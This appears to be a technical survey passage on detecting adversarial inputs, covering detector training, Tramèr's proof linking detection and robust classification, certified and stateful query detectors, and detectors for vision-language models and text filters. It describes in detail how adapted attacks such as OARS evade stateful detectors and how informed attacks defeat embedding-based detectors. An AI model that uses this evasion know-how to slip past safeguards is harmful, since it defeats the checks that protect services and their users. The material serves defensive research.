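RADAR's second stage used only the orthogonal attack, and there is some sign of forgetting. On the ImageNet classes, its ResNet-18 detector had an area under the curve of 1.00 on static PGD images before that stage and 0.95 after it. Afterward it scored 1.00 on the orthogonal attack, so the attack designed to evade the detector was now easier to detect than the static one. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) attributes the drop to the network's shallower design. Mixing static attacks into the second stage would test whether forgetting was the cause.

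The attack can also oscillate by itself. Yin and colleagues first tried the combined loss that Carlini and Wagner had used, but the search often got stuck, with the classifier's answer flipping between right and wrong while the detector kept flagging the image. They switched to a loss that, like the selective attack, targets the detector only once the classifier is wrong. A detector trained against the first version would have learned mostly from failed attacks.

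### A fainter signal to learn from

An attacker who adapts during training removes whatever evidence the detector has just learned to use. Yin and colleagues compare their method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack could in theory make images from other classes indistinguishable from real images of the detector's class. The best detector would then assign every image a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.693. Limiting the perturbation prevents this by keeping the altered images close to their originals.

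Detectors are still hard to train under this budget. Yin and colleagues found that a step size that had worked for training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier gave their detectors no robustness. They used 40 small steps per attack instead, and name the amount of computation this takes as a major drawback. Lapid and colleagues likewise got their best detector with 100 attack steps and adopted that setting.

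Training a detector on static attacks first can help when perturbations are small. In the journal version of RADAR, this first stage clearly improved the CIFAR-10 detectors, especially the ResNets, at budgets of 1 and 2 brightness steps, but the benefit shrank as the budget grew. In a separate test with one small network, validation loss was slightly higher after the first stage, so the advantage may depend on the design.

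Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, train their detector to treat only successful attacks as adversarial, and these become rarer as the detector improves. If a batch contains one successful attack and 100 other images, the attack hardly affects the average loss. They therefore average the loss over the successful attacks separately and give it the same weight as the average over all the other images.

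### The cost in false alarms

Training against an informed attacker pushes a detector to flag images that look almost clean, including some that are clean. Metzen and colleagues' procedure may make this worse, because at σ close to 1 the attack can produce harmless images that are still labeled "adversarial". They excluded such images from their tests but don't mention excluding them from training.

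The drawback is clearest with the verifier, which classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier on the same images. The two must therefore disagree on at least 7.7% of those images. Keeping false alarms near 5% requires a threshold lenient enough to accept some images for which the verifier scores another class higher, and an attacker can exploit that leniency. Even with this threshold, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, the verifier would raise about 130 false alarms for each PGD attack it caught.

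Removing the signatures reduced the share of PGD attacks that got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

RADAR leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Lapid and colleagues say this avoids any trade-off, but users get no answer when a clean image triggers the detector. That happens to one clean image in 20 at the threshold the paper uses to measure attack success.

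### What the training gains

Training against adaptive attacks makes detectors harder to evade. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed it from their method, the share of PGD attacks that got past the CIFAR-10 verifier in one comparison rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Yin and colleagues' detectors also kept some of their robustness when Tramèr's team attacked them, while the robustness of several other defences in the same study fell to almost nothing. But those attacks cut the reported robust accuracy of Yin and colleagues' generative system by about a third, and that of their integrated system by nearly two thirds. RADAR's scores come from tests with a visible weakness, so they could fall further.

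It is less clear that a trained detector is better than a robust classifier with a confidence threshold. Joe and colleagues compared the two. Their network places each image in a feature space with one centre per class and an extra centre for successful attacks, and it flags images that lie too far from every class centre. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of clean images, then attacked it on CIFAR-10 using targeted PGD that took its detection rule into account, with a budget of just under 8 brightness steps.

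| System | Successful attacks, % | Accuracy on clean images, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold | 100 | 98 |
| Joe and colleagues' detector | 19 | 84 |
| The same, without the extra centre | 28 | 87 |
| Classifier trained on PGD images, with a confidence threshold | 15 | 87 |
| Classifier trained with TRADES, with a confidence threshold | 11 | 83 |

The extra centre for adversarial images helped, but both robust classifiers, which had no separate detector, still did better on this attack. Joe and colleagues report that their method beat both on CIFAR-10 when they took other kinds of perturbation into account. That would be an advantage for a system whose attackers don't keep to one norm, though this result also depends on the designers' own attacks.

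## What proofs say about detection and robust classification

In Joe and colleagues' comparison, robust classifiers did slightly better than a detector trained against informed attackers. There is a mathematical reason to expect the two approaches to perform similarly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a robust detector can build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. The classifier needs no extra training data, but running it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

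The proof treats a classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system succeeds on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which it succeeds. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

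### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at distance ε. Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at distance ε/2. To see why, take an image x on which the system succeeds, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

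d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and any label the system gives it must be correct.

Suppose each input is a single number. Clean inputs of class A lie between 0 and 2, and those of class B between 8 and 10. The detector accepts these two ranges and rejects everything else. An attacker who can change an input by up to 5 can move 2 as far as 7, which the detector still rejects, so the system is robust at distance 5. The classifier built from it is robust at distance 2.5. If the attacker moves 2 to 4.5, the classifier searches within 2.5 of that point, from 2 to 7, finds 2 as the only accepted input, and correctly answers A. But a change of 3.5 can move 2 to 5.5, where the classifier searches from 3 to 8, finds 8 as the only accepted input, and wrongly answers B.

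Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that repeats each bit three times has two valid messages, 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits never turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. Picking the nearest valid message corrects only one error. It restores 001 to 000, but two errors can turn 000 into 011, which is nearer to 111. In Tramèr's proof, clean images correspond to valid messages.

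Limits on robust classifiers therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can exceed 60% robust accuracy at ε, no detector with that clean accuracy can exceed 60% at 2ε. (The published text has ε/2 at this point, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by up to ε, to a point x̂ that the classifier mislabels. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both x and x̂. Because the classifier is robust at ε/2, it labels the midpoint correctly. That label differs from x̂'s, so the detector rejects x̂.

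In the example above, a classifier might label inputs below 5 as A and inputs from 5 upwards as B. With ε = 5, the detector rejects everything from 2.5 up to 7.5, which includes an attack that moves 2 to 7. It would also reject a clean class-A input at 3, even though the classifier labels it correctly.

In general, the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, labels 93.7% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps. The detector built from it would cover perturbations of up to 16 steps, but would answer correctly on only 73.7% of clean images.

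Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but the proof of the converse also requires a point halfway between any two inputs. Such midpoints exist for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms when inputs can take any real value. If inputs must be whole numbers, there is no midpoint between 0 and 1, and the proof can fail.

### A plausibility check on published detectors

A claim to have a robust detector at ε implies a claim to have a robust, though slow, classifier at ε/2. Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. Many papers give only error rates, so Tramèr calculated a lower bound on the implied classifier's robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the original classifier's clean error rate from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at ε/2.

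The table compares some of these figures, in percent, with the best classifiers known in 2022. The clearest case is Miller and colleagues' detector, whose results imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance.

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
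|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20 steps | 81 | 59 |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
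| Added noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8 steps | 66 | 79 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beat the best known one. Most of the 12 led by a wide margin, but one led by only 7% to 5%, although Tramèr describes them all as far beyond the state of the art. The largest gap was 74% to 0%, for Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST detector at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget exceeds the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute a genuine picture of another digit, which a detector would have no basis for flagging.

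Classifiers have improved since 2022, but not enough to make the largest ℓ∞ claims plausible. Lee and colleagues' results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at a budget of 10 brightness steps, and another detector's results imply 80% at 13. The leaderboard record is 73.7% at a smaller budget. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so no classifier on the leaderboard can beat 73.7% at either budget. This record is for ℓ∞ attacks and doesn't update the ℓ2 comparisons.

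RADAR's error rates at 16 steps are 5% on clean images and at most 5% on attacks. By the same check, these rates imply a classifier whose robust accuracy at 8 steps is 90% minus the original classifier's error rate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the implied classifier would beat the current record unless the original classifier got more than 16% of clean images wrong.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed, but an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues got every adversarial image past it.

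### How strong the argument is

Most of the surveyed papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr reads their results as estimates of the worst case. The measurements may be correct, but the check makes it implausible that they would hold against every attack within the budget.

A defender of these detectors could also accept the implied classifiers but call them unremarkable, because nobody can run them when the detector is a deep network and the search in step 2 is a hard optimisation problem. Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new images. A method that greatly improved robustness with the same data would therefore be surprising, even if it ran very slowly.

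Newer evidence weakens this reply. The leaderboard's top classifier was trained on 300 million synthetic images and is listed as using no extra data, so computation can improve robustness without more real photographs. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also reports severe overfitting in adversarial training, but looks for a remedy in better learning algorithms. This evidence doesn't show that more computation on each input, as in Tramèr's construction, would help as much.

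The theorem also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. An attacker can change the top left corner of a picture with one small patch and then the bottom right corner with another, but no single small patch can make both changes. This measure therefore violates the triangle inequality, and the proof does not apply to it.

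### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, so its robust accuracy doesn't depend on how good the testers' attacks were. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra "abstain" class and certified classification and detection together.

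They used interval bound propagation, which gives each colour value a range from x − ε to x + ε and works out the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, then before any ReLU the outputs have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where W holds the layer's weights, b its constant terms, and |W| the weights without their minus signs. These ranges are safe but too wide. If two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2.

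An image passes if, for every wrong class k and all scores z within the final ranges,

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

where y is the correct class and a is the abstain class. The wrong class then never beats both of them. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent, next to the certified classifier that Tramèr used for comparison.

| Detector's ℓ∞ budget | Detector, clean accuracy | Detector, certified accuracy | Classifier, certified accuracy at half the budget |
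|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 44.4 | 36.4 | 39 |
| 16 steps | 33.6 | 32.1 | 33 |

Tramèr reports certified figures of 37% and 32% for the detector and takes the close match as support for the factor of two. However, this compares only one pair of methods, and Tramèr concedes that the comparison means less here because, with unlimited computation, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every altered image.

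*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several abstain classes and raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. An extra layer could merge these classes into one without changing what the network does, but it would also widen the ranges. In a small demonstration with 400 points, certification failed on 13 with two abstain classes and on 21 with a single class and an extra layer. With ten abstain classes, the network sent nearly all adversarial images to a few of them and did worse than with one, until the researchers added a penalty for unused classes.

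Detection still lowers accuracy on clean images. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, PGD succeeded on 3.9% of images against the system with an abstain class and on 6.7% against a certified classifier without one. But the system with an abstain class had an error of 5.0% on clean digits, compared with 2.3% for the other classifier.

### Efficient detectors from certified classifiers

Wong and Kolter (2017) pointed out in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that a certified classifier can also serve as a detector. It rejects any input for which it can't certify that the label stays the same within ε. If x̂ is an adversarial version of x, then x lies within ε of x̂ and gets a different label, so certification must fail. The detector therefore catches every adversarial example within ε of the original image, but it also rejects clean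 images that it can't certify.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, aimed to make such detectors fast enough for real-time use. They use the margin q, the gap between the highest class score and the next highest, and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. For any successful attack within the budget,

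q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

because the attacker has to wipe out the correct class's lead before giving a wrong class one. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of √2·L·ε or less therefore misses nothing. On SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1, it rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. The last budget allows an average change of about 4.6 brightness steps per colour value.

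Zhang and colleagues report that rejecting inputs whose certified radius is below ε gives more false alarms, 22% at a budget of 0.1. But by their formula, the certified radius is q/(√2·L), which makes the two rules identical. The difference probably comes from how they calculated the radii for the comparison.

Their inequality also allows a more lenient rule. If the detector rejects only margins up to half of √2·L·ε, an image and its adversarial version can't both get through, because their margins would add up to more than the √2·L·ε that the inequality allows. At a budget of 1.0, false alarms would fall from 95% to the 58.5% measured at 0.5. This is Tramèr's ε/2 rule in another form. Under this rule, though, an attacker could start from an image that the system would have rejected and alter it until the system accepts it with a wrong label.

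No useful value of L is available for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input by running a ten-step attack from that input. With this estimate, their simpler detector reduces to rejecting any input whose label the attack changes. This rule approximates Tramèr's converse, but uses a quick search instead of an exact one and a radius of ε instead of ε/2. It takes about 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

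With an ordinary VGG16, the simpler detector caught every attack image in the main CIFAR-10 test, but it also rejected 30% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. At 0.1, it would raise about 295 false alarms for each attack caught if one input in 1,000 were an attack. A more robust classifier helps, as the equivalence predicts. Adversarial training cut the second detector's false positive rate at 0.5 from 94% to 32%.

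They count between 62% and 83% of the CIFAR-10 attacks as both detected and certified. But the condition for certification depends on the clean original, which a defender never sees. Testers can check the condition afterwards, but users can't tell which detections are guaranteed. An attacker can also search for perturbations that don't meet the condition.

On ImageNet, their best result was catching every tested attack with 3.6% false alarms, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. At the usual image size, that budget is enough to change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each.

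All this work turns classifiers into detectors. The plausibility check relies on turning a detector into a classifier, and Tramèr considers an efficient method for that implausible, at least with the same kind of search.

### Abstaining when inputs can be anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) set no limit on perturbation size in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen freely, and returns a classifier that can abstain. They prove that this classifier makes few errors on the test batch and rarely abstains on natural inputs, even if the attacker has full knowledge and unlimited computing power.

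Suppose the correct rule labels numbers inside some interval positive and all others negative. In training, the numbers from 3 to 5 are positive, and those below 2 or above 8 are negative. The interval could end anywhere between 5 and 8, so a test input of 6 might have either label. Abstaining there avoids a mistake and affects few natural inputs, because if many fell in that gap, some would have appeared in training.

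The guarantee requires a class of rules with bounded VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Deep networks have a far larger VC dimension, so guarantees of this kind are of little use for them unless there is an enormous amount of data.

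The learner also has to see the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses a classifier. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which extends the theory, notes that Goldwasser's team proved these inputs are necessary. A detector that must judge each image as it arrives doesn't have them in advance.

### Attackers with limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem counts every perturbation within the budget, including any no attacker could find in practice. Suppose every natural input carries a digital signature. Other valid signatures exist, but nobody can compute one without the secret key. A detector that checks signatures could stop every real attacker and still fail the theorem's worst-case test, so its success wouldn't imply a robust classifier.

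In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders who both have limited resources. They compared detection with mitigation, in which the defender tries to answer adversarial inputs correctly instead of flagging them. For classification, they proved that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative tasks, where an input can have many acceptable outputs, they constructed a case in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, if certain cryptographic tools exist.

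In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a rewritten version of that paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that defeats all defenders with much less computing power or a defence that withstands all attackers with much less computing power. "Much less" means less than roughly the square root of the stronger side's resources, or about a million operations against a trillion. An earlier result by Gluch et al., in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, had left a third possibility, a watermark that proves who trained a model.

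The proof depends on each input having one correct label. The defence flags an input when two models disagree about it, since at least one of them must be wrong. In a generative task, two different answers may both be acceptable, so disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong.

Gluch and colleagues also construct a classification task in which no efficient defender can detect the attack. Each natural input contains a visible bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A classifier can easily learn the task by reading the visible bit. The attacker replaces the visible bit with a random one, which is wrong half the time. Without the decryption key, a defender can't do much better than guess the label, and can't tell the altered inputs from natural ones.

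This task is built around encryption, and photographs have no such structure. The theorem guarantees that image classification has either an attack or a defence of the kind described, but it doesn't establish which.

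## Detectors in systems where the attacker is restricted

Many real attackers have less freedom than the worst-case attacker in Tramèr's theorem. Someone attacking an online image service can often send pictures and read the answers but can't see the network's weights, and so can't compute its gradients directly. Someone attacking a chatbot through its text box has to write words. Because of restrictions like these, a detector can look for something other than a faint perturbation.

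### Detecting the search instead of the image

Attackers who can't see the weights can estimate the gradient from the service's answers. One common attack, NES, sends n noisy copies of the current image x and computes

∇L ≈ (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

where each uᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ sets its size, and L is the loss calculated from the class probabilities that the service returns. Patterns that raise the loss count for more, so the sum points roughly uphill. This takes about 900 queries for one CIFAR-10 image. Attacks that see only the predicted label can need tens of thousands.

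Most of these queries are near-duplicates. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries on ImageNet was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between random pairs of photographs. A detector that stores past queries can look for these near-duplicates. Because it compares images with one another, it doesn't have to learn what a perturbation looks like.

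Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. It sorts colour values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most small changes.
2. It writes the image as one long row of numbers and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It turns each run into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the run changes. A secret random number goes into the calculation, so attackers can't compute the hashes themselves.
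4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint, and flags the image if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of one earlier query.

A colour value that crosses into another bin changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so two near-duplicates usually share most of their fingerprint. A lookup table keeps the search time nearly constant however many fingerprints are stored, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

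Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, within seven queries on average for all but one slow method. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%.

An earlier detector, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, bans accounts that send similar queries. In Li and colleagues' comparison, attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, and rejects the query instead of banning the sender.

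The detector's memory is finite, though, so the operator has to clear it periodically, perhaps once a day. Li and colleagues calculate that an attacker who waited after each refusal until the memory was next cleared would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. That estimate is for a single image, and an attacker could work on many images in parallel.

### Harmless near-duplicates

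Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse how far such a detector can avoid false alarms and still catch attacks. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags exact matches. The attacker adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation β. If the original values are whole numbers, all of them round to the same numbers after the noise with probability

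q = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detection rate is then at most 1 − (1 − q)(1 − α), where α is the false positive rate. (The published formula has the probability that *every* value changes in place of 1 − q. That limit is valid but much weaker.) For an image with 3,072 values, q is 99.8% at β = 0.1 but only 7% at β = 0.15. A detector that demands exact matches therefore fails quite suddenly as the noise grows, and one that accepts looser matches will flag more harmless images.

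In experiments with up to a million images, Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off in Blacklight and in PIHA, a similar detector with a different kind of hash.

Collections of unrelated photographs are an easy test for false alarms because they contain few near-duplicates. Real users resend pictures, edit them and upload frames from the same video. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 sequences of successive stills from camera footage. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its standard settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar.

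### The OARS results

Every refusal gives an attacker some information about which queries the detector treats as too similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to adapt six existing attacks, and called the adaptation OARS. The table gives the success rate of the best of the six attacks, in percent, before and after adaptation. The last row is for a detector that protects a malware classifier.

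| Detector and data | Ordinary attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 99 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0 | 100 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29 | 99 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28 | 100 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91 | 100 |

Three of the six adapted attacks succeeded at most half the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, but a defender has to stop the best attack. Stricter settings didn't help much. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's matching threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The best attack succeeded 95% of the time when Blacklight and PIHA ran together.

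The detectors did make attacks more expensive. The NES attack on CIFAR-10 took about 1,500 queries, up from about 900. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries add less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues report is about $18, for an attacker who sees only labels and wants one particular wrong answer on ImageNet.

Blacklight still stops attackers who haven't prepared for it. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), it flagged 95% to 100% of runs of several recent attacks but missed a version of the paper's own attack adapted to evade it.

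### Adding the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues' detector, from June 2026, adds a second check so that the first can be less strict. The first phase groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but with random rounding and wider bins. The second phase examines each group of at least 15 queries. It takes the probability that the classifier gave to one class, the class it predicted for the first image in the group, and follows this probability from query to query. A search builds each query on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. The Ljung-Box test, a standard test for patterns over time, measures this with

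Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over gaps k = 1, 2, …, h

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between the probability and its value k queries earlier. The detector flags the group if a Q this large would occur less than 2.5% of the time without any such pattern.

On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 98% of the queries from each of five attacks. On average, 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight with its standard settings. This figure, which Lee and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of flags that are wrong, so it would rise if attacks were rarer than in their test. A second experiment is easier to interpret. For each data set, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, including the camera stills that had defeated Blacklight. With no false alarms in 300 sequences,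 the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Footage of a slowly changing scene might also produce a drifting probability, and a larger test could show how often that happens.

The evidence that the detector stops informed attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two OARS attacks against the first phase alone, on 20 images per data set, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their versions of these attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98% with a few thousand queries on average. Lee and colleagues' versions were therefore probably weaker than the originals. They acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out successful attacks, and they did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift from the second phase.

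Some attacks may also finish before the second phase begins. The detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the fastest ordinary attack got past PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of three queries, with a perturbation budget of nearly 13 brightness steps.

The detector used only about 25 MB of memory in the largest experiment. It saves space by limiting how many groups it tracks and dropping those that have gone longest without a new query. It could therefore drop a group before the group reached 15 queries if an attacker spread a search over a long period, or if a busy service received many similar harmless images.

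### Models that read images and text

A record of past queries is no use against an attacker who prepares an image on another model and relies on it transferring to the target, since this attack needs only one query. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, seem to be more vulnerable to transfer attacks than image classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites a study that reports almost 100% success on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are secret. Detectors for these models therefore have to judge each image by itself.

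In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply four of the older geometric signals to such models: average distance to the nearest neighbours, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and feature density. They compute these on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image, or an image together with its caption. The embeddings of clean images vary mostly along a few directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks push images off the region these directions span, and prove that this increases their average distance to a random clean image. The proof assumes that the attack moves the embedding well away from the clean region, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps the embedding close to it.

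Against static attacks on one version of CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score had an area under the curve of at least 0.996 on five image collections. On ALBEF, a model that computes a joint embedding of image and text, its area under the curve on ImageNet was 0.99 for an attack on the image embedding but 0.52 for one on the joint embedding. The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the image embedding. LID, which also used the joint embedding, reached 0.79 against the attack on the joint embedding.

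Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector but not which clean images it will use for comparison. This attacker subtracts a tenth of the detector's score from the attack's objective. The table gives the area under the curve for attacks on the image embedding, using Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

| Model | Nearest neighbours, static | Nearest neighbours, informed | LID, static | LID, informed |
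|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detector as robust, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Across all their tests of this kind, the nearest-neighbour score under the informed attack ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, and the LID score from 0.32 to 0.95. A poor attack may partly explain the higher LID scores. In five of the 20 LID comparisons, the informed attack was easier to detect than the static one, although the detector's settings also differed between the two tests.

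The sparse-autoencoder paper, from May 2026, takes a different approach. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Here the list has 32,768 features with 64 active, and the autoencoder learned it from 500,000 images without any adversarial examples. The researchers then used 800 clean and 100 adversarial images to pick the K = 256 features that respond most strongly to attacks. The detector's score for an image x is the average number of these features active in each patch t of the image:

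N(x) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ,ₜ(x) > 0]

where T is the set of patches, aᵢ,ₜ is the activation of feature i at patch t, and the bracket counts 1 when the feature is active. The threshold is the score that only 2% of clean images exceed. It comes from 100 images, so about two of them determine it.

The full detector averages this score over three layers of the model. The researchers chose its features and threshold on one image collection and tested it on another, using test sets that were half adversarial. It caught 96% of attacks on average, and 93% of its flags were correct. A simpler detector that uses the raw activations caught nearly every attack, but only 71% of its flags were correct.

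The false alarm rate was sometimes far off target, which these averages don't show. When the detector was calibrated on medical images and tested on ordinary photographs, the precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged 22 of 100 clean images in the worst case, instead of the intended two. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would produce about 220 false alarms for each attack caught.

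The choice of layer mattered most when the detector faced an attack method it had not seen. It caught 28% to 58% of these attacks using only the layer that passes image information to the language model, 83% to 98% using only the first layer of the vision network, and 90% to 99% using all three layers. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports no test in which the attacker tries to avoid the selected features, so its results belong with those for static attacks.

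### Filters for text

An attacker can move a colour value by one step and leave the picture looking the same. Text has no equally small step, because replacing even one word makes a visible change. Early automated attacks on language models produced strings of near-nonsense, which are easy to spot. A perplexity filter looks for them by measuring how badly a language model predicts the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

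Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The filter rejects text whose perplexity is too high. A windowed version checks each stretch of the text separately, so that it can catch a short run of nonsense in a long, fluent prompt.

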